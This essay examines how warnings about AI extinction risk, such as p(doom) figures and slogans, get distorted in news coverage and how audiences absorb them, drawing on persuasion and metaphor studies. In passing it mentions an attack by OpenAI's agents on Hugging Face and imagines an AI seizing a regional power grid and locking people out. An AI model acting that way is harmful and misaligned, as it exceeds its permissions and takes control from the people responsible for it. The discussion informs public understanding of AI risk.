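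Fast Company calls p(doom) a "score" on a scale from zero to 100, and reports that Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, "is only a 10" and that the journalist Casey Newton "is a 5". This wording turns the probability of an event into a trait of a person. Fast Company also explains a high score as a conviction that AI is willing to eliminate humanity and will succeed. The willingness is an addition, since p(doom) is only the probability that the catastrophe happens.

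Some of the answers make more sense as conversation than as forecasts. Emmett Shear, OpenAI's chief executive for 72 hours in November 2023, gave 5 percent on good days and as much as 50 percent on bad ones. Jan Leike, then one of the leaders of OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, gave a range from 10 to 90 percent. A listener can learn very little from that range except that Leike thinks the danger is real.

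In September 2026, estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI reached people outside the circles where they were discussed socially. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic among millions who discovered that AI researchers routinely calculate this risk. Inside a laboratory, Axios explains, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Outsiders heard it more as if Boeing's head of safety had given the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. People who expect safety officers to base their figures on tests will take the same number as a much firmer claim than people who have heard the question discussed at parties.

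### What happened to one forecast in September 2026

The panic began when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and announced it on X. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on the stage of training that produces a base model. In his first post, which Harici (2026) reproduces, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", but he gave no deadline or probability.

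Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was right. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, who had worked on the persona selection model, then posted too. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes all three. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes Hubinger's forecast in the same words as Axios: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." The table shows what each of the three people claimed.

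| Speaker | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, on what people building AI believe | AI "could kill us all" | "by the end of the decade" | None |
| Hubinger, on his own view | AI kills all humans | "within the next decade" | More than 10% |
| Marks, on what AI developers believe | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | "in the next few years" | None |

Only Hubinger gave a number, and his deadline was the longest. Later reports changed the deadline, the speaker, the number and the hedges.

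**The deadline.** Axios opened its report with a warning from all three that AI could destroy humans "this decade", a few lines above Hubinger's own words. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article puts the risk at more than 10% "this decade", while the article itself says "within the next decade". This decade ends in three or four years, and the next ten years end in September 2036. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean a little over 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger's worry is about systems that don't exist yet, so his figure for the next few years could well be lower, but nobody can work it out from what he wrote.

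Some reports mixed up Hubinger and Coxon. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributes Hubinger's number to Coxon and adds roughly Coxon's deadline, although the key points below it attribute each man's words correctly. Chen's site is a minor one, but L'Express, looking back on September, also reports that Coxon was convinced of a 10% probability within ten years, and that he was referring to p(doom). Briefly News' *Shut It Down* (2026) correctly attributes the number to Hubinger but calls him a former Anthropic researcher, a description that fits Coxon. The distinction matters because a current employee has more to lose by speaking than a former one and, to a suspicious reader, more to gain from publicity for the company.

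In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport quotes Hubinger's post accurately, but the title turns one person's claim into a threat by the company. Others decided that the post was marketing, although Coxon had written in advance that his warning was not a marketing stunt. According to Axios, people widely treated the post either as a blunder or as deliberate scaremongering by a company weeks away from selling shares to the public.

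*Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) dropped "more than" from Hubinger's 10% figure, as L'Express did, which turned a lower limit into an estimate. It also added a condition, "without proper safeguards", that is not in Hubinger's post. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that researchers had acknowledged "a non-zero chance", a phrase that would also cover a chance of one in a billion.

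MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, carries a BBC text in which AI is advancing so quickly that "there is a greater than 10% chance" of it killing everyone. An almost identical sentence on GDN Online includes "he believes" before the figure. An editor either cut those two words from one version or added them to the other. Without them, a researcher's opinion reads like a finding.

Hubinger wrote in one sentence that AI could kill all humans, and in the next that he thought "it" was more than 10%. Several reporters joined the two into a 10% chance that AI "could" kill all humans, which strictly means a 10% chance that AI will be able to. Most readers probably understood what he meant, but Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* put the joined version in quotation marks as if it were his, just before quoting his actual words.

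The same Financial Express article was otherwise among the most careful. It explained that the figure was Hubinger's own, not Anthropic's, and that he had later called the risk from existing models low. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* pointed out that Hubinger's forecast covered a longer period than Coxon's warning. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* warned that Coxon's argument was more specific than the summaries of it. Coxon had called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, but had not called it fake.

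Mistakes are easier to notice than accurate reports, so we can't tell from these examples how common the errors were. The errors appeared in the parts that people share, the headlines, summaries and opening lines, where someone had to fit two or three people's statements into one sentence. Direct quotations were mostly accurate. Briefly News got Hubinger's job wrong but quoted his post correctly, apart from spelling out the ">" sign.

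GDN Online noticed a different gap, that Hubinger did not explain how AI systems could come to wipe people out. Even an exact copy of his post would have lacked that explanation.

### Why this warning went further than earlier ones

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's reach with that of earlier resignations. Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, his warning that the world was in peril drew about a million in two days. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days and had reached 164.8 million when Tom's Guide published *How AI 'Could kill us all'*. View counts don't measure how many people read or believed a post.

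Hubinger's reply had 9.6 million views when the BBC wrote its report, so far more people had seen the post without a probability than the post with one. This may be why people began to attribute the 10% to Coxon, whose name they already knew.

Lichtenberg offers two explanations for the difference in reach. The first is timing. American opinion had turned against new data centers in February and March 2026, and by September 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought building them rapidly was not a good thing. People already annoyed with AI companies were readier to hear bad news about them. The second is what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time it comes up, so more people repeat it. A cascade can start by chance, for example because a large account shared one post and ignored an earlier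 one just like it. It can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence about whether he is right.

Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and says the events of 2026, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, had since dried the ground. He also thinks fear is the simplest story to tell. Among the practical causes, he notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal*, and he suspects Coxon asked safety groups to share his post. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo also happened to appear on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert still concludes that nobody involved, including Coxon, knew the post would spread so far.

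These explanations came after the event and concern a single case, so they can't be tested against each other. Timing is the best supported, because Leike, Sharma and Coxon said fairly similar things and opinion about the industry had measurably shifted. But Sharma's post came out just as opinion was turning and still reached an audience about a hundredth the size of Coxon's. Sharma's warning lacked a sentence as plain as "it could kill us all", and no senior colleague confirmed it within hours.

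### How wording changes in copying

*Meme-tracking and the Dynamics of the News Cycle* (2009), by Jure Leskovec, Lars Backstrom and Jon Kleinberg, measured the same kind of drift on a much larger scale. The researchers extracted the quoted phrases from about 90 million news articles and blog posts from the last three months of the 2008 American presidential campaign. People seldom quoted a remark in just one form. Sarah Palin's long sentence accusing Barack Obama of "palling around with terrorists", for example, appeared in many lengths and wordings. To follow the versions of a remark as a single item, the researchers had a program link each phrase to longer phrases that nearly contained it, then cut the weaker links until every group led back to one long phrase. Attention to a phrase typically peaked on blogs about two and a half hours after it peaked in the news media.

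That method measures attention well because it ignores small differences in wording. For the same reason, it can't distinguish a harmless variant from a damaging one. Changing "within the next decade" to "within this decade" is a tiny edit that cuts the time by more than half.

Matthew Simmons, Lada Adamic and Eytan Adar studied variants of quotations in *Memes Online* (2011). They chose quotations because quoted text ought to change least, and found that it changed often. The likelihood of a change depended on the authority of the source and the kind of site that was copying. The pattern of new variants also differed from what they would expect if everyone had copied the same original, which suggests that people were copying one another's copies. Hubinger's words changed less than this, perhaps because his post was short and any reporter could look it up. Most of what went wrong in September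 happened in paraphrase, which a study of quotations would have missed.

The closest evidence on paraphrase is an experiment, *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), in which Mehdi Moussaïd, Henry Brighton and Wolfgang Gaissmaier had people pass information about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, along chains of ten. The messages became shorter, less accurate and increasingly different from chain to chain. People's judgement of how dangerous triclosan was got passed on more faithfully than the facts. Participants adjusted the message to fit what they already thought, and the adjusted message then influenced the next person. In computer simulations of this process, small initial biases grew more extreme, even when the original message contradicted them.

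The September reports partly fit this pattern. They kept "Kill all humans" and "10%" but tended to drop "personally", "more than" and the low risk from today's models. But most reporters were only one step from the original posts, so these details were lost in a single retelling, not along a chain. The experiment is probably a better guide to what happened next, when people told their families about something they had seen online. If it applies, people who already distrusted AI companies would have made the story more alarming when they retold it, and people who thought it was all marketing would have made it less alarming.

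A fixed slogan may not behave like facts about triclosan, because people can remember its exact wording. P(doom) has kept its spelling since 2009, but its use has moved from a forum joke to a warning in the news. A program that tracks phrases would not detect that change.

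## What audiences take from short messages about AI risk

View counts show how far a warning travelled, not what people took from it. A message about AI risk can have three separate effects:

- Attention: people think of AI when they think about dangers, or become willing to do something about it.
- Concern: people rate the danger as more likely or more serious than they did before.
- Restating: people can explain the argument in their own words, including why an AI system might come into conflict with humanity.

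How much the atoms sentence worries someone doesn't show whether they can explain it. No published experiment seems to have shown people the shoggoth, the atoms sentence, the paperclip story or a bare p(doom) and then tested whether they could restate the argument. Any judgement about which steps of the argument a newcomer would learn from a slogan therefore depends on interpreting the slogan itself, and studies of other messages are indirect evidence.

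The closest attempt to measure what people take from short messages about AI risk was an informal poll, described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Over four rounds, about 570 Americans gave their p(doom), read one short argument, and gave their p(doom) again. The poll also asked "Do you understand this argument?", but people can answer yes when they have misunderstood it. The poll therefore measured people's concern and how well they thought they had understood the argument.

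In the main round of 500 people, 65% gave the same p(doom) afterwards, 20% (about 100 people) raised it and 15% (about 75) lowered it. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a gap that large would appear about 7% of the time. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, which claimed only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. People rated it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. In an earlier round, which paired each argument with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and seven raised them.

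The argument from expert opinion did worst. It mentioned 5% as an example of experts' probability of extinction, and a commenter suggested that people who had started with a higher estimate moved towards that number. If so, including a p(doom) in a message can reassure people whose own estimate was higher.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known evidence that a short metaphor changes how people reason comes from a study that described crime in two ways. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city, with the same crime statistics in both versions. Students who read about a beast tended to propose catching and jailing criminals and passing harsher laws, while those who read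 about a virus tended to propose finding the root causes, reducing poverty and improving education.

Four online experiments with 185 to 347 people each examined how this worked:

- Changing a single word, "beast" or "virus", was enough to change the proposals.
- Thinking of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor had no effect, so the word had to describe crime.
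- People who could choose one issue to investigate further chose issues that fitted the metaphor they had read.
- When the metaphor came in the last sentence instead of the first, it no longer affected that choice.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor shapes how people interpret what they read next. They reported a larger difference in opinion between readers of the two metaphors than between Democrats and Republicans. Hardly any participants noticed the influence, and they usually cited the statistics as their reason. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013) reported later experiments in which the metaphor affected even people who couldn't remember it.

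If this applied to AI, it would matter whether people saw the monster before or after an explanation of the training. But other researchers have not always found the effect. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) pointed out that the original studies had no neutral version of the text and had not asked people's opinions before they read it. The text also contained other phrases, such as "defense systems have weakened", that could support either metaphor. In four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, they added a neutral version that called crime a "problem" and tested the text with and without the supporting phrases.

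Steen and colleagues found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word the text used. The first three experiments, with about 250 people each, had a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but less than a 30% chance of detecting a small one. The researchers calculated that they needed at least 967 people for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect. They recruited enough for the fourth experiment and again found no effect.

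Thibodeau and Boroditsky later reported in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that they had replicated their results. They compared the new data with their data from 2008 to 2011, because opinion on issues such as crime can shift over time. The two teams' results leave it uncertain whether one word reliably changes what people want done, and any such effect is probably small. A metaphor might have more influence on an unfamiliar subject like AI training than on crime, which people already know a good deal about, but these experiments can't show that. They measured which solutions people preferred and, in two cases, what they wanted to investigate, without asking anyone to restate an argument.

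### The metaphors people choose for AI

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 Americans for a metaphor by having them complete the sentence "AI is like" between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted the 11,790 usable answers into 20 common types with a clustering program and by hand.

Tools and brains were the most common types, at 10% each, followed by search engines at 9%. Robots, including the Terminator, made up 8%. Only 2% chose a living thing that grows and might escape human control, and 57 people (0.5%) chose a thief. None of the 20 types was a monster in a mask.

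About 4% of the people Cheng and colleagues studied compared AI to a genie or a similar magical figure. Genie stories usually warn about wishes, but most people who chose this metaphor wrote about the genie's powers and left out the warning.

The researchers also scored how human-like, warm and competent each metaphor made AI sound. To score human likeness, for example, they compared the probabilities a language model gave to "He is a teacher" and "It is a teacher". Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and the warmth score by 41%, while the competence score fell by 8%. The shoggoth meme reached the *New York Times* during the same months, so the public's picture of AI was becoming friendlier while the meme was at its most visible.

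Cheng and colleagues tested how well the metaphors predicted trust in AI and willingness to use it. Demographic details, the date and how much people used AI accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the type of metaphor raised this by three percentage points, and adding the three scores raised it by another six, to 21%. Together, these factors accounted for 18% of the variation in willingness to use AI. People who chose "thief" trusted AI less, and people who chose "god" or "brain" trusted it more.

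These figures don't show that a metaphor changes anybody's trust. Participants chose their own metaphors, so a person who already distrusted AI companies may have picked "thief" for that reason. Cheng and colleagues say their data can't support causal conclusions. Writing the metaphor first may also have influenced participants' later answers about trust. Trust is related to concern, but the study didn't test whether people could explain how AI works, and the researchers told them that accuracy was not the point.

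### Who thinks of AI without being prompted

Open-ended surveys can measure how readily people think of AI as an extinction risk. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. About 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 25% for cosmic events such as asteroid strikes. When the polling company YouGov gave people a list to choose from in 2023, about 17% picked AI. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may find the idea plausible only once someone mentions it, or may worry about looking silly if they raise it themselves. The share may well be higher now, because the survey took place two years before the panic of September 2026.

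A study described in *Paper Summary* used ten surveys of 50 people each to test whether media items could make American and Dutch audiences more aware that AI might cause human extinction. Awareness rose in 26% to 64% of participants, depending on the item, with an average of 40%. In a group of 50, a result of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so some of the spread between items is probably chance. People would also be expected to think of AI just after reading or watching something about it, and the researchers did not check how long the effect lasted.

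A message that gets people's attention may not lead them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to see which might mobilise them. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and don't connect a story about extinction to their own lives. Yudkowsky's sentence at least addresses the reader, but nobody has tested whether that helps.

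Coxon's warning about extinction reached a very large audience less than a year later. People may share a frightening post without joining a campaign, or public mood may have changed in the meantime.

### Concern about extinction and about present harms

Some critics think that warnings about extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines with short introductions about extinction, another read five about present harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read none. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York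 Times*.

The extinction headlines raised concern about catastrophe. On a five-point scale, people who read them rated AI's capability to cause a catastrophe 0.28 points higher in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third, which is about the same as one person in four moving up a point. On a ten-point scale, the rise in the third experiment was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

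Concern about present harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. The best evidence that extinction headlines distract from present harms came from the second experiment, in which people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this difference just missed the usual threshold for significance. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been due to chance. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than extinction, and more likely to cause them.

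The experiments measured concern after a few minutes of reading. A legislature or funding body has limited time and money, so it might neglect present harms even if every member rated them as serious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, similarly treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to regulators' attention, funding and expertise.

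How a message presents AI risk can affect how much concern it raises. *if trying to communicate about ai risks make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about AI risk. Every story raised concern, but stories with identifiable victims raised it more than stories with statistics. The researchers attributed the difference to how vivid people found the stories. Vividness has nothing to do with whether an argument is sound. A p(doom) is a statistic, and "everyone dies" names no particular victim, so neither has the advantage of an identifiable victim.

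How researchers measure a change in concern can also make it look larger. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks, and 79% then said they had become more concerned. When AI Impacts compared people's estimates before and after an argument, only 20% of the estimates had gone up. The two studies used different materials, but asking people whether something has made them more worried probably also encourages them to say yes.

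### The Harvard talk

On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, drawing out his case and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

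About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Roughly half of those 89 worked outside universities, 15% were retired, and only 4% were undergraduates. They had chosen to come, and before the talk 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll with the same wording.

The median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to 60–80%, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people, 61%, did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised it. The table shows how the changes varied with people's familiarity with the subject.

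| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the event, the familiar and unfamiliar groups gave similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why the unfamiliar group moved more. People who had already heard the arguments had less to learn from them, which may be enough to explain the pattern. The fall among experts came from two people, too few to show a trend. People also rated their own familiarity only after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed what they thought counted as "a little".

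The survey had no control group, so it can't show how much of the change the talk caused. People who have just heard a speaker argue that AI could kill everyone may give higher numbers out of politeness or because they can tell what he hopes to hear, even in an anonymous poll. Some people also give a slightly different answer when asked the same question twice. Asking a similar audience the same questions before and after an hour on another subject would have shown how much estimates move without the talk. AI Impacts ran a small version of such a test with an argument about music, which got results much like those of the real arguments.

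Another weakness is that 40 of the 129 people who answered the first survey did not answer the second. If sceptics were more likely to skip it, the results would overstate how much the event persuaded the audience. Even so, 29 people became more concerned and six less, which is unlikely to be random variation. The event probably did raise concern, at least for that evening.

Nobody tested whether the newcomers could restate the argument. Their confidence in their estimates rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the audience as a whole. They may have understood the case, or an impressive speaker may have made them feel surer. The talk and discussion also gave them about an hour of explanation, which readers of a slogan don't get.

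### What people can restate

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading researchers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement includes none of the four steps of the argument. In a Rethink Priorities survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. People's objections to the argument are the best evidence of what they think it says.

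Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* categorizes the reasons people gave in their own words for disagreeing. Many thought other threats were more pressing, and 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Another 8.8% said that AI would be under human control, a direct objection to step 4 (capability). About 5% said that AI couldn't cause harm because it wasn't sentient, sophisticated or autonomous enough. Sentience plays no part in the standard argument, so anyone who raised it was rejecting an argument they had supplied themselves. The survey didn't ask people to state the argument they were rejecting, so it is unclear how many others did the same.

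Experts can make this mistake too. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with postgraduate training or professional experience in machine learning. About two thirds were academic researchers and 9% were AI safety researchers. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one answered, "AGI will develop their own consciousness and try to eliminate humans like many movies." Someone could reject this film scenario and still accept all four steps.

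Field also asked how well people knew several terms from AI safety research, including "instrumental convergence", the name of step 3. The abstract states that only 21% had heard of it, while a table gives 63% as the share who had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Both numbers come from the same five-point question, and the abstract describes its number wrongly:

- 63% chose "never heard of it" or "heard of it".
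- 21% chose "know a fair amount" or "know it well".
- The remaining 16% must have chosen "know a little".

At least 37% had heard of the term, plus an unknown number of those who chose "heard of it". The abstract should say that 21% knew the term fairly well. That is still a small share for a sample that included safety researchers, most of whom came through a fellowship in the field.

People who knew the term were slightly less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But the cause could also run the other way, because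 people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Only about one in ten of the people he emailed replied, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to do so.

To test whether reading changes minds, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four texts:

- "Myths and Moonshine", in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell summarises the fears about alignment.
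- "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Bill Joy's well-known warning, which is mostly about other technologies.
- *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of rapid progress in the near future.
- A *WIRED* article about preventing malicious use of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the baseline.

Participants rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the different texts produced similar results. They found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect.

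Field's reading test measured concern, and his question about terms measured whether people thought they knew them. Neither required anyone to explain an argument, and whether people know a term is a poor guide to whether they have the idea. Most of his respondents barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems. Many of them therefore already believed something close to step 3 without knowing its name.

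## When a slogan replaces the argument, and how to prevent it

People can hold an idea without knowing its name, as many of Field's respondents did. They can also repeat a phrase fluently without being able to give the reasons behind it, in which case the phrase has replaced the argument. This seems to happen in four stages. Someone learns a phrase without its reasons, using it marks them as a member of a group, they come to mistake familiarity for understanding, and people who disagree then attack the phrase. No study has followed anyone through all four stages, so the evidence for each comes from a different source.

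### From phrase to password

In *Guessing the Teacher's Password* (2007), Yudkowsky recalls that at nine he was proud of knowing that light, sound and matter were waves. Years later he spent three days thinking about the wave equation before he saw why it was true, and then realised he had never known what physicists meant by "wave". The essay also describes a teacher who asks students why the side of a metal plate facing away from a radiator feels warmer than the side facing it. Students get no credit for saying "I don't know", so one offers "because of heat conduction?", a phrase the teacher has been using during the term. Yudkowsky calls this a password. Heat conduction gives no reason to expect the far side to be warmer, so a student who understood the phrase would have been puzzled.

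Yudkowsky's test is whether the words change what a person expects to observe. His own sentence about atoms can fail the test, because a person who is asked why an AI would kill people can recite it and satisfy the questioner without any idea which ways of training an AI would make that outcome more or less likely.

Members of a group reward each other for using the right words, much as a teacher rewards students. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton (1961), in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, a study of "brainwashing" in Communist China, quotes the linguist Edward Sapir: "'He talks like us' is equivalent to saying 'He is one of us.'" On X, the shoggoth drawing served partly as this kind of sign of membership. A member who asks what a slogan means risks looking like an outsider, which may be why the reasons behind it seldom come up.

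Lifton's better-known term is the "thought-terminating cliché", a short, definitive-sounding phrase that people use to end discussion of a complicated question. His example is "bourgeois mentality", which officials applied to anyone who wanted to express themselves or hear another point of view. In the debate over AI, the closest equivalents are "doomer" and "hype", which let a speaker dismiss an argument without answering it.

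The comparison has limits. Lifton thought everything else in thought reform depended on the authorities' control over what people read, heard and said, and nobody has such control over the AI debate. He also says that this kind of language exists to some degree in every group and that all systems of belief depend on it. His book therefore describes an extreme form of something ordinary, and is not evidence that either side in this debate resembles a cult.

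### Why familiar words feel understood

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) found that people overrate their understanding of how things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener.
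3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, with a cause linking each step to the next.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding of the items again.

People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain. Rozenblit and Keil concluded that most people's knowledge of the world is much shallower and patchier than it feels to them, according to Edge's *What Scientific Term or Concept Ought to Be More Widely Known?* (2017). They named this effect the illusion of explanatory depth.

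People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Remembering a slogan is like remembering a capital city, but the argument behind it is a chain of causes, like the workings of a zipper, so people who know the slogan may wrongly conclude that they know the argument. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people who know how to operate a device similarly think they know what happens inside it. Someone who knows when to say "paperclip maximizer" may likewise think they understand the argument behind it.

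Words that appear constantly in the news can produce this false confidence. In the survey behind *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty*, over 70% of participants said they could explain climate change, but only about 41% chose the definition and explanation that scientists accept, from three options each. So at least 29% said they could explain it and then chose wrongly.

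Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, criticise Rozenblit and Keil's rating instructions as ambiguous, so some ratings may have changed because people reinterpreted the scale. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* found that ratings also fall when people explain something unrelated, so part of the drop may be a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap. Neither point suggests that people's first ratings were accurate. Nobody seems to have run the experiment on AI slogans, so we don't know how strong the illusion is for them.

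### Objections to the phrase

When a phrase becomes the public form of an argument, critics naturally attack the phrase. In September 2026 the political news site Talking Points Memo mocked AI researchers for comparing their estimates of the chance of extinction ("I'm an under 10% guy") and asked where the numbers came from. That is a fair question about p(doom), and it is far from settled. But a critic could discredit every percentage without refuting any step of the standard argument for AI risk.

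The writer for Talking Points Memo seems to have seen this, and in the same article warns left-leaning critics against dismissing the researchers' warnings as scaremongering. The writer accepts that developers are building very fast systems that often do things nobody intended, and asks readers to imagine one that takes over the electrical grid in the Pacific Northwest and shuts people out. This is close to steps 1 (goals) and 4 (capability), on a smaller scale. The writer also agrees with the AI critic Gary Marcus that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields from which they expect it to come. Unlike the complaint about percentages, this is an objection to the argument itself, because it casts doubt on step 4.

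Supporters can focus too much on the wording too. Much of the argument over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was about whether "everyone" and "dies" were justified and whether the title needed a "probably". A reader could follow all of it without learning why an AI might end up with the wrong goal.

### The case for short forms

The first reply to Yudkowsky's post about passwords gives an innocent explanation for what he describes, which is that people learn language by copying others before they know exactly what the words mean. A child who has memorised that photosynthesis is how plants turn light into food doesn't yet know about the pores in a leaf, but can add that detail when the next textbook covers it. Yudkowsky accepts that "heat conduction?" might be a first step, if the student goes on to ask what it means and what it predicts. So a newcomer who knows only that the AI "does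 not hate you" has learned that the worry isn't about hatred, and has a phrase to look up.

Short forms can also lead people to long ones. A reader who buys *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because of the title also gets the reasons, and Helen Toner's posts about the labelled shoggoth presumably taught some people how the training works. Nobody has counted how many people move from the short form to the long one. Still, without slogans, most people would never encounter the argument.

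People who know an argument well need a quick way to refer to it, even if they reject it. Thorstad can object to "instrumental convergence" in a title because his readers know which claim he means. Without the term, he would have to restate the claim every time.

It may also be reasonable to use a term without fully understanding it. Most people who talk about gold couldn't tell it from similar metals, and they rely on people who can. The philosopher Hilary Putnam called this a division of linguistic labour. By the same reasoning, someone could repeat the atoms sentence and leave the details to specialists.

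This last defence is the weakest, because the comparison with gold depends on experts agreeing. Jewellers who test a ring agree on whether it is gold, but AI researchers' estimates of the risk differ enormously. People who defer to specialists on AI therefore have to choose which ones, and a slogan doesn't help them choose. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that relying on outside sources may strengthen the illusion of understanding, because people can feel they know whatever they could easily look up, and may trust that an authority has given a deep explanation when it was shallow.

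Researchers have found the illusion of explanatory depth in experts as well as novices, and *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may have it in their own work. Someone who once knew the argument but has used only its name for years may not notice how much of it they have forgotten.

### "Stochastic parrot"

Critics of large language models have a slogan with the same problem. In a 2021 paper, the linguist Emily Bender and three colleagues described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training text, according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". "Stochastic" means random according to a probability distribution. Bender explains in an interview with education researchers, *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), that a model therefore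 doesn't usually repeat its training text word for word.

The phrase spread widely enough to beat "ChatGPT" and "LLM" in the American Dialect Society's vote for the AI-related word of 2023, according to Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab*. By the time the interview was published, the paper had more than 8,000 citations. The phrase doesn't explain all of those citations, since Google's reported dismissal of two of the authors also drew attention to the paper.

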